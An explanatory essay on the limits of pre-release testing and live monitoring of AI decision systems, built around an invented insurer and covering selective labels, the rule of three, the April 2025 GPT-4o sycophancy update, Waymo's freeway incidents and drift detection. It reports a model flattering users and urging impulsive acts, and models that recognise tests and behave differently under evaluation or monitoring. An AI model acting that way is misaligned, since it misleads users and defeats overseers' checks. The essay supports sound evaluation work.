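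Leaving refused cases out of the training data doesn't solve the problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender who retrains only on accepted applicants can end up arbitrarily far from the right model, even if the population never changes. In their example, 90 percent of applicants belong to a common type and 10 percent to a rare type, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, θ, which can be zero or any positive number up to a fixed maximum. Applicants of the rare type score θ, those of the common type score −θ, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least zero. Training chooses the θ with the smallest loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the outcomes:

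Loss on all applicants = 0.9 × log(1 + e<sup>θ</sup>) + 0.1 × log(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>)

Loss on accepted applicants, once θ is above zero = log(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>)

The loss on all applicants is smallest when θ is zero and the lender accepts everyone. But if θ starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the rare type and sees them all repay. The loss on these accepted applicants keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing 90 percent of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its records show perfect repayment. The model is deliberately crude, with only one weight, and the proof doesn't show how often this happens to real lenders.

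Valdrighi and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The lender still has the application forms of the people it refused, so it can assume a range for each person's chance of repaying and train the model against a pessimistic estimate within that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that complete data would produce, and it performed almost as well in a simulation of lending. However, the lender needs some basis for choosing the range, since a range of 0 to 100 percent is always correct but gives only a loose bound.

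In lending, missing outcomes also hide wrongful refusals more than bad loans. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when the model was stricter than the loan officers, but not when the model would have approved someone the officers had refused, because no loan was made. Bad loans cost the lender money and show up in its accounts, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant. Insurers see even less than lenders, because a bad loan ends in missed payments, whereas a false claim that the insurer has paid may never be discovered. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of accuracy and fairness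 for all applicants.

An insurer can create a feedback loop by investigating only the claims with the highest fraud scores. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer whose model weighs two warning signs, each with a true weight of 1. The insurer always picked claims in which both signs were at their strongest. Those claims provide information only about the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them equally well. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled on wrong values. They settled on the correct values when the insurer picked claims at random, with suspicious claims more likely to be picked. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this method always works, and testing it on real data would require a set of claims that an insurer had investigated at random.

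Information from outside a feedback loop can weaken it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) models software that keeps sending police back to neighborhoods where they have found crime before, regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes that residents reported reduced this effect but did not remove it. Successful appeals likewise weaken the insurer's feedback loop without removing it.

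A more reliable remedy is to investigate a random sample of flagged claims before refusing them. If the insurer sampled 200 a month, it could expect to find about 40 valid claims, more than enough to show that the flags are not 99 percent correct. It would have to pay for about twice as many investigations as a company of its size would carry out at Fremtind's rate, and most would only confirm that a claim was invalid.

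### How common the gaps are

Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for an early data problem that compounds and causes harm later. In 2020 they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa who applied AI in fields such as health, farming and credit. Of these, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to surface. The most common kind affected 54.7 percent of practitioners and arose from contact with the physical world, as when the weather shifted a traffic camera. Others arose from developers' lack of knowledge of the field (43.4 percent), conflicting incentives (32.1 percent) and poor documentation between organizations (20.8 percent). One underlying reason, according to the study, is that models bring prestige and jobs while careful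 work on data is hard to measure or reward.

The 92 percent figure describes the study's participants, not companies in general. The researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts, more than half worked at startups, and 74 percent had collected data from scratch. An insurer with decades of records has different problems, such as labels that nobody can correct.

Public datasets often lacked accurate records of their licenses and sources. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers widely used to adapt language models. The main hosting sites listed no license for about 70 percent of the datasets, a share the auditors reduced to about 30 percent by searching for the original terms. Many of the listed licenses were wrong. GitHub's listing was more permissive than the true license in 29 percent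 of cases, often because someone had mistaken the code's license for the data's. Information about the original sources was also often lost as successive developers merged and repackaged the collections. A company that trusted these listings could have trained a commercial product on data that its creators had reserved for research.

More recent surveys suggest that firms have built governance structures faster than they have fixed their data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Forty percent of the financial firms named data availability and quality as an obstacle to adopting AI, including 49 percent of traditional institutions and 34 percent of financial technology firms. Data quality was already one of the top two barriers in the 2020 edition. Among vendors, 72 percent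 cited their clients' incomplete or poor-quality data, 46 percent cited clients' old or disconnected systems, and 23 percent cited clients' immature or inconsistent data governance. Vendors have a motive to blame the client's data when a product disappoints, so the firms' own figure may be closer to the truth.

Digital IT News' *2026 Global Data Management Benchmark Report Released by EDM* (2026) covers a survey by the EDM Association, an industry group. More than 70 percent of organizations reported formal governance structures, but many lacked the funding and measurements to make them work. An insurer in this position might have a data committee and a written policy but nobody with time to find out why so many claims are dated to the first day of cover.

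### Company documents and generative AI

A language model that answers questions from company documents can fail in ways a scoring model doesn't. In a common design called retrieval, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

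This kind of search ranks passages by how similar their subject is and doesn't check whether they are still valid. Suppose the insurer's 2023 policy wording gave customers 30 days to report water damage and the 2026 wording gives them 60. The two passages are almost identical, so either may rank first, and the model may put the wrong deadline into a well-written letter. The insurer can't safely delete the old wording, because it may still apply to a customer who bought cover in 2023. Instead, the insurer has to attach a date and a policy version to each passage and have the software select the right version before it searches by subject. If a claims manual contradicts a later memo, someone with authority has to decide which one applies. The company may have avoided that decision for years because experienced staff knew which document to ignore.

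Retrieval can also show documents to the wrong people. The software may read all the files through one account with broad access. Unless it then checks each employee's access rights, a clerk who asks about typical payments for back injuries may receive details from a colleague's medical file. The check only works if those rights are set correctly. A folder mistakenly shared with the whole company may have done little harm while nobody knew it existed, but a search by subject can find it within seconds. When a file is deleted, its text must also be removed from the search index, which holds its own copies. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 74 percent of financial firms named data privacy and protection as a risk of AI, more than named any other risk.

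The insurer can put its own documents in order, but it usually can't inspect the language model's training data, partly because suppliers keep it secret. In the same survey, 63 percent of financial firms used internal processes built on another company's general-purpose model. If the retrieved passages don't answer a question, such a model may fill the gap with another insurer's rule or a law that no longer applies, and nobody can trace the source. Mahari and colleagues warn that developers who don't understand their training data may let it overlap with the test data. A high score on a public set of insurance questions may then show only that the model has seen the answers, so the insurer needs to test it with its own unpublished questions.

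### What datasheets, validation checks and lineage tools catch

A datasheet is a standard description of a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing and suitable uses. It can reveal that two departments give the same field different meanings, or that a label records a decision. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a marine project in which even a field note about the time of a lunch break helped the team diagnose a fault and save much of a rare dataset. A medical robotics project lost four months of data because collaborators had changed the format and the records didn't explain the change.

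Writing datasheets takes time from the people who know the data best, and it becomes impractical for models that draw on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates summaries automatically from stored records. But neither a person nor a tool can document a fault that nobody has noticed. Whoever writes the insurer's datasheet might list the date of damage without knowing about the default.

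Validation checks look for errors in the data. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues for them because input errors can cancel any gain from a better algorithm. The simplest checks confirm that a value has the right type and falls within a plausible range, for example that an age isn't negative. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found such checks necessary but insufficient at Meta, where some models use tens of thousands of fields and retrain every few hours or days. Engineers often needed longer than that to fix a bug, so models retrained on corrupted data in the meantime. The test data was usually corrupted in the same way, so the bad model passed. Fixing the bug could then make performance worse again, because the model had adapted to the broken values.

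False alarms were the main problem with Meta's first method, which alerted engineers whenever the share of filled-in values in a field dropped by more than 30 percent. So many of these alerts were false that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. A replacement compared each day's data with several earlier days, including the same day of the week, and grouped related fields together. In a case study at Instagram, its precision, the share of alerts that pointed to a real problem, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Shankar and colleagues also describe a trade-off, which no threshold removes, between blocking retraining so often that an outdated model stays in use and blocking it so rarely that a broken model gets through.

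The insurer's default date would pass all of these checks because it has the right type, falls within the policy period and fills the field. If the form has always worked this way, there is also no sudden change to detect. Counting the claims dated to the first day of cover would expose the fault, but only if someone thought to do it.

Lineage tools record which tables and programs produced each field and which models read it. They are most useful after someone has found a fault, because staff can list every affected model and decision without searching through code. This works only if the insurer has connected every program that handles the data, and the record breaks off when an analyst copies a table into a spreadsheet and uploads the result. Reconstructing lineage afterward takes a lot of work. Volunteers working with Mahari and colleagues went through about 500 academic papers by hand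 to recover the original sources of the text in the public datasets.

A complete record still doesn't show whether a value is true. The insurer could learn from it that 3,000 refusals relied on the default date, but assessors would have to reopen those files and phone some of the customers to find out which claims were valid.

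## Why testing before release misses what happens in use

Before release, an organization tests its system on cases with known answers and uses the result to predict how the system will handle new ones. The insurer might give its claims model 3,000 recent claims that senior assessors have already decided and look for a particular mistake, such as scoring a burst pipe as a flood. If the model never makes that mistake in the test, managers will be tempted to conclude that it never will.

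The forecast depends on the test claims resembling future claims in kind and proportion, and on each one adding independent evidence. The assessors' verdicts also have to be right. The system tested has to be the one that goes live, with the same cutoff and claim form, and it has to process test claims exactly as it would real ones.

### How much a clean test proves

Even if every assumption holds, a clean result leaves room for many failures. Suppose the model makes the mistake on a share p of all claims. The chance that it avoids the mistake on one randomly chosen claim is 1 − p, so the chance that it avoids it on n claims in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A clean run becomes implausible once p is so large that the run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

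(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p, where p is the failure rate, is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month the test can't rule out, at 100,000 claims |
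|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 percent | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the model may still make the mistake up to about 100 times a month. That figure is an upper limit, the highest rate that fits the evidence, and the model may never make the mistake at all. To lower the limit to one mistake a month, senior assessors would have to decide three months' worth of the insurer's claims a second time. Ordinary use soon produces more cases than the insurer can afford to test, so customers will often encounter a rare failure before the testers do.

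The rule also doesn't hold if the tests aren't independent. A team might take 300 claims and write ten slightly different wordings of each. Versions of the same claim tend to pass or fail together, so in the worst case the 3,000 tests count as only 300, and the limit rises to 1,000 mistakes a month. Taking 3,000 claims from a single storm would cause a similar problem.

### When the test cases differ from live cases

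Suppose 2 percent of the insurer's live claims come from tenants, but the test includes no tenants' claims. The 3,000 clean tests suggest at most about 98 mistakes among the other 98,000 monthly claims. They provide no direct evidence about the 2,000 tenants' claims, and the model could get all of them wrong. Adding more homeowners' claims to the test would not show how the model handles tenants' claims.

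If the test had included tenants in proportion, it would have contained 60 of their claims. Sixty results without a mistake would give a limit of 5 percent, or 100 mistakes a month among tenants alone. The insurer would need 300 tenants' claims to bring that limit down to 1 percent, far more than a random sample would contain.

Testing before release works only for groups the team has thought of. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people change how they phrase requests as they get used to a model. Even a test set made from last month's real questions will therefore go out of date. A supplier's test on other organizations' cases can also differ from real use, as hospitals found with a sepsis warning model from the software company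 Epic.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that testing the model alone leaves out the rest of the system. They accept that testing before release finds some kinds of failure, but argue that it can't fully predict how a system will behave with real users.

### Why models with equal scores can behave differently

In an insurer's old records, nearly every burst-pipe claim comes with a plumber's invoice. One model might learn to recognize these claims from the customer's description and another from the invoice. Nothing in the training data would favor one model over the other, and both would do equally well on a test with old claims. If the insurer then lets customers claim before the repair, the second model will start refusing valid claims because they have no invoice.

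*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on test cases from the same source as the training data. The usual test can't distinguish the good models from the bad ones. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of need failed for a different reason, since a wrong target pushes every model toward the same defect.

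D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A modeler can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so both fit the early data equally well. But about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5 percent in the second. The modeler's forecast may depend on the value of D at which the computer began its search.

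The researchers looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of one model on the same data with the same code. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies classified an average of 75.9 percent of images correctly, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

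Pixelation that severe is an extreme condition, and the copies differed much less under some other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger model that had first learned from far more images reduced the problem but did not remove it. It got 55.5 percent of the pixelated images right, and its copies differed less on them, by 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, however, the spread was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

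The study also tested models closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Language models with similar scores on a sentence-comparison task differed widely in how strongly they linked occupations to gender. The exact figures don't apply to today's models, which are far more accurate, but the reasoning still applies to an insurer that retrains its model every month. Each retraining can produce a model that relies on different clues, even if its test score stays the same, so last month's evidence of how the model handles unusual claims may no longer hold.

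D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for each behavior the organization needs. One method is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. The insurer could remove the invoice from 200 valid burst-pipe claims and see whether the model now refuses them. If several models have equal overall scores, the insurer can choose the one that passes. For health AI, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend adding test questions that focus on failures specific to the setting, written with experts and members of the public. Either method would reveal the insurer's problem only if somebody already suspected that the invoice affected the model's decisions.

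### Varying answers and recognizable tests

A language model's answer can change from run to run, so passing a test case once doesn't mean the model will always pass it. Suppose an insurer's language model misreads a particular claim in one run out of 20. It will pass a single test of that claim 95 percent of the time. By the rule of three, the insurer would need about 60 runs of the claim to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake.

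Testing many different claims once each gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it doesn't show which claims are unreliable. It can also make a useless repair look successful. If the model fails on a claim half the time and an engineer rewrites the prompt after seeing a failure, the next run has a 50% chance of passing even if the new prompt makes no difference. Repeated runs don't replace testing a variety of claims. Running 50 claims 60 times each produces 3,000 results, but they are mostly evidence about those 50 claims.

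A different problem is that some language models can recognize a test and may behave differently in it than in real use. Test cases often have signs that give them away, such as invented names or an unusually tidy story. Adding more cases with the same signs doesn't help. The rule of three is then misleading, because the test no longer samples the behavior that customers will meet.

Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of a manipulated test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, but a language model may learn during training to distinguish tests from real use without anyone planning it. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using real requests from the company's records, with private details replaced. They can also compare a sample of live answers with the test results. The problem mainly concerns language models and agents,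 because a simple scoring model that reads the same few fields in both settings has little information that could reveal a test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

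OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, rating those responses with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

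| Check before release | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good, but no release test specifically tracked sycophancy |
| User trial | A small number of users tried the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked freely with the model | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

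A few testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good test results. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weak evidence because OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that flatters people to win their approval will do well in a trial that measures approval. A trial with ten times as many users would only have measured the same thing more precisely. A short trial also can't show how flattery affects someone over weeks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the withdrawal, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

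OpenAI could have foreseen this failure. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its written principles for model behavior discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not yet turned any of this work into a test that updates had to pass.

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic model on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

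Afterward, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgment. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give detailed feedback, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

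A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, but it won't catch other failures that nobody has written tests for. Giving more weight to testers' impressions could catch a wider range of problems, but it could also raise false alarms, because testers may feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Neither account includes a figure for how often that happens, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI ignored a reliable warning or one of many vague ones. OpenAI accepts that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems.

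### Waymo's crash record and the freeway closures

An imperfectly tested system can still perform better than the people it replaces. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the full distance.

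Waymo calculated these figures itself, with some adjustments. It raised the human figure to allow for unreported injuries, because many human crashes never reach police records. Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Their *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo calculated, but the study counted a broader class of crashes over an earlier and shorter record.

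On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

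The crash record and the closures don't contradict each other. Waymo's human benchmark covers ordinary streets but not freeways, so the 82 percent figure doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. The figure also counts only crashes with injuries, so it leaves out a car that enters a closure and endangers workers without hitting a worker.

Even a failure that causes injuries can barely change an average if it is rare enough. Suppose that one mile in a thousand involved some unusual condition in which the cars had 50 times their normal rate of injury crashes. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, and Waymo could still report 81 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers. A city could use that average to decide whether to allow the cars, but it would not show the risk to a construction crew that works in the unusual condition every night.

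California's order reflected this difference by removing the cars from freeways, where the regulator had seen a specific danger, and leaving them on city streets, where the evidence in their favor is strongest. Published crash rates suggest that more people would have been hurt if human drivers had replaced the cars everywhere.

The failure was also already known by November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that similar incidents on May 18 had led to restrictions and corrective measures. Those measures evidently didn't cover every closure. A repair needs its own test, and the rule of three applies to that test too. If a company staged 30 closures after a repair and its cars handled all of them correctly, they might still mishandle up to 10 percent of closures like those, and the test would provide little evidence about closures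 with a different layout.

### Adversarial testing, shadow trials and staged release

Random samples contain few rare failures, so organizations also search for them directly. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system fail. Someone testing an insurance system might submit a claim with two causes of damage or an invoice in another language. In an afternoon, a skilled tester can find a failure that would appear once in 50,000 ordinary claims.

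Testers choose unusual cases on purpose, so if they make the model fail in 12 of 500 attempts, that doesn't mean it will fail for 2.4 percent of customers. To estimate the real rate, the insurer has to search its records for similar claims and count them. Testers also find mainly what they look for. In April 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but GPT-4o's problem was that it flattered people who had no bad intentions.

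In a shadow trial, the new system processes live cases while staff continue to decide them, and nobody acts on its output. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list such trials among the steps that should come before broad release. The insurer can test the model on current claims in their true proportions, prepared by the same software that will be used after release. A shadow trial would therefore reveal the fault in the model that relies on having a police report on the day of the burglary. It also reduces the problem of missing outcomes, because staff still investigate and pay some of the claims that the model would have refused.

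A shadow trial still compares the model with staff decisions, which may be wrong. If the two disagree on 5 percent of 100,000 monthly claims, senior assessors will have 5,000 disputed files and can probably review only a sample. They should also review some files on which the model and staff agree, in case the model has learned the staff's mistakes. The trial can't show how people will react to the system, such as whether clerks will follow its scores without thinking or fraudsters will adapt to it. It also works less well for chatbots. The software can draft a reply to each real message, but the customer answers the human clerk's reply, so the trial can't show where a conversation with the chatbot would have led.

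In a staged release, a system is put into real use on a small scale first. When Waymo announced service in four new cities in July 2026, it planned to carry only employees at first and the public later. It also tests on a city's freeways before it offers freeway rides there. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway driving was open in only five of the company's 13 operating areas when the pause began. The staging didn't prevent the incursions, but it limited how many cars could make the same mistake, and the company could withdraw freeway service without stopping all its taxis.

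A small first stage of a release reduces harm more reliably than it reveals rare failures. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000, or about ten a month across the insurer's business. If the first region handles 5,000 claims a month, the fault will occur there about once every two months, and a one-month trial has roughly a 60 percent chance of missing it. A fault that affects only coastal flooding will never occur in an inland region, however long the trial lasts. The insurer would learn more from two small regions with different housing and weather than from one region of their combined size.

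Each stage also has to last long enough for the results to come in. OpenAI expanded its update to all users within two days, before it had recognized the problem. Insurance customers may take months to appeal a refusal, so an insurer that expands after four weeks with few appeals has learned little about wrongful refusals. The insurer can shorten the wait by having assessors recheck a random sample of refusals in the first region each week, before the letters go out.

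## What monitoring of live systems can and cannot detect

Once the insurer's system is in use everywhere and handles 100,000 claims a month, staff can read only a small part of its output and have to infer the rest from measurements.

Monitoring usually takes six steps. The insurer chooses signals, such as the refusal rate in each district or the number of successful appeals. It sets a baseline from the values those signals had while the system worked acceptably. Software then logs each decision, compares recent values with the baseline and alerts someone when the difference exceeds a limit. A person then diagnoses the cause.

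Mistakes in the early steps limit the later ones. If the log doesn't show whether a claimant rents or owns, nobody can compare the two groups afterward. If the baseline comes from a month in which the system was already refusing valid claims, such refusals will count as normal. If it comes from July, the rise in burst-pipe claims every January will look like a fault in the system.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories and lists what practitioners find difficult about each. The report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is based on three workshops held for NIST in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers.

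| Category | A question for the invented insurer | A difficulty in the NIST report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the model still flag the right claims? | Correct answers are missing, and drift is hard to detect |
| Operation | Does every claim get a score on time? | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Do customers understand their refusals? | Collecting feedback is a burden on users |
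| Security | Has anyone learned to get forged claims through? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Do refusals follow current insurance law? | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Are refusals making one district poorer? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single case |

Some barriers affect every category, including a lack of trusted standards, pressure to release quickly, the cost of monitoring and a shortage of qualified staff. One workshop participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report collects what participants and papers mentioned, so it shows which problems practitioners recognize but not how common they are.

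### Why uptime and error rates miss silent failures

Software teams monitored their systems long before they used AI. Two standard measures are uptime, the share of time a system responds, and the error rate, the share of requests that end in a technical failure such as a crash. Both work well for the faults they were designed to detect. If the insurer's database goes down, claims stop getting scores and engineers hear about it within minutes.

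When a model refuses a claim because the date of damage is wrong, nothing fails technically. The model still returns a score and the letter goes out on time. A system could refuse every valid claim and still have perfect uptime and no logged errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, therefore argues that teams also have to monitor the data, the model's behavior and the effects on users.

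The refusal rate is more informative, but errors that cancel out can leave it unchanged. If the model begins refusing 1,000 more valid claims a month and paying 1,000 more invalid ones, the rate stays at 10 percent. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar problem with banks' credit scores. If one change among applicants raises the predicted risk and another lowers it, an analyst who looks only at the average may conclude that nothing has changed.

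### When the correct answer comes late or never

The direct way to measure wrongful refusals is to compare decisions with the ground truth, but the ground truth often arrives too late to be useful. Suppose a bank accepts 100 customers and predicts an average default risk of 5 percent over the next 12 months. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that the bank has to wait the full year to find out whether about five of them default. If the model is wrong, the bank will have spent that year lending based on its predictions.

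Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, uses "blind period" to mean the time between a decision and learning whether it was correct. This period lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and indefinitely for refused claims that nobody investigates.

Organizations therefore use substitutes, such as an earlier or more convenient outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that health care developers use billing codes or laboratory results, or count patients who return to hospital within 30 days when the outcome they care about is return within 90 days. The insurer could count complaints in the two weeks after a refusal. Like medical cost in the hospital software, these proxies can differ from the real outcome in a way that harms one group.

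Another substitute is the model's own confidence. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 refusals a 90 percent probability of being correct. If its probabilities have been accurate in the past, the insurer can estimate that about 900 are right without investigating any. But if a court then declares a common exclusion invalid, the model will still assign 90 percent to refusals under that exclusion, and the estimate for 1,000 such refusals will still be about 900 even if all of them are wrong. Solozobov notes that these methods tend to overestimate performance in this situation, when the organization most needs an accurate figure.

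### What drift detection measures

The most common substitute is to check whether the incoming cases still resemble the old ones. Banks often do this with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides cases into groups, or bins, and compares each bin's share of the baseline, e, with its share of recent cases, a:

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

A bin's term is zero if its share hasn't changed and positive if the share has risen or fallen, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. Increases in some bins therefore can't cancel out decreases in others.

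Suppose half of the insurer's claims used to come from houses and half from apartments, and the split is now 60 to 40:

PSI = (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the population is stable, and an index above 0.25 means it has changed substantially. The shift from 50/50 to 60/40 would raise no concern, because the split would have to reach about 66/34 before the index passed 0.1.

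Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that such cutoffs are hard to justify statistically, because the PSI also depends on the number of cases and bins. With 10 bins and only 100 recent claims, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, so a small branch would often get a warning when nothing had changed. With 100,000 claims, that average falls to about 0.0001.

The size of the index is also a poor measure of harm. If tenants' share of claims doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the PSI is only 0.014, far below the cutoff. But if the insurer trained its model without tenants' claims, the model now handles 2,000 more claims a month that it may misjudge. A high value may come from a change in measurement. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats several recent credit inquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record, every customer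 gains an inquiry and appears riskier, although none has become riskier. The index can't distinguish this from a real change in the customers, so someone has to investigate.

A more basic limit is that the PSI stays at zero if the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs doesn't. Suppose 2 percent of claims fall under the exclusion that the court has declared invalid. If customers keep filing the same kinds of claims, that share stays at 2 percent after the ruling. In every bin a equals e, so ln(a/e) is zero and the index is too. Yet the 2,000 refusals a month under that exclusion, which were correct before the ruling, are now all wrong.

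A better formula would not help monitoring detect a change that affects only the correct answers, because the inputs look the same as before, and so do the scores the model calculates from them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested several substitute measures on such changes, which Solozobov introduced artificially into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. All of the measures showed exactly zero difference in every test. A combination of them detected every change that affected the inputs but missed those that affected only the correct answers. Artificial changes may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the perfect detection rate for input changes is weak evidence about live systems. The failure to detect the other changes is more general because it follows from the mathematics.

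In practice, changes often affect both the inputs and the answers. News of the ruling might encourage more customers to claim, which would raise the index. The insurer's lawyers will also know about the ruling and can tell the team that maintains the model, which is easier than detecting the change from any statistic.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the opposite problem, alarms about harmless shifts. Its method measures how much different models disagree about new cases. For example, the two models that recognized burst pipes by different clues would begin to disagree once customers submitted claims without a plumber's invoice, and that disagreement would justify an alert. The method raised few alarms about harmless shifts. However, it can't detect the effect of the court ruling, because models trained on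 the old answers would all still refuse the affected claims.

### How many decisions an audit needs

An audit can detect a change in the correct answers because senior assessors decide a random sample of claims again, as in the fairness test. The insurer needs a larger sample to detect a smaller change.

In the earlier example, the system wrongly refused 2,000 of 100,000 claims a month, or 2 percent. Suppose the insurer wants to know if this rises to 3 percent, which would mean another 1,000 wrongly refused customers every month. For two periods with error rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of audited cases needed in each period is approximately:

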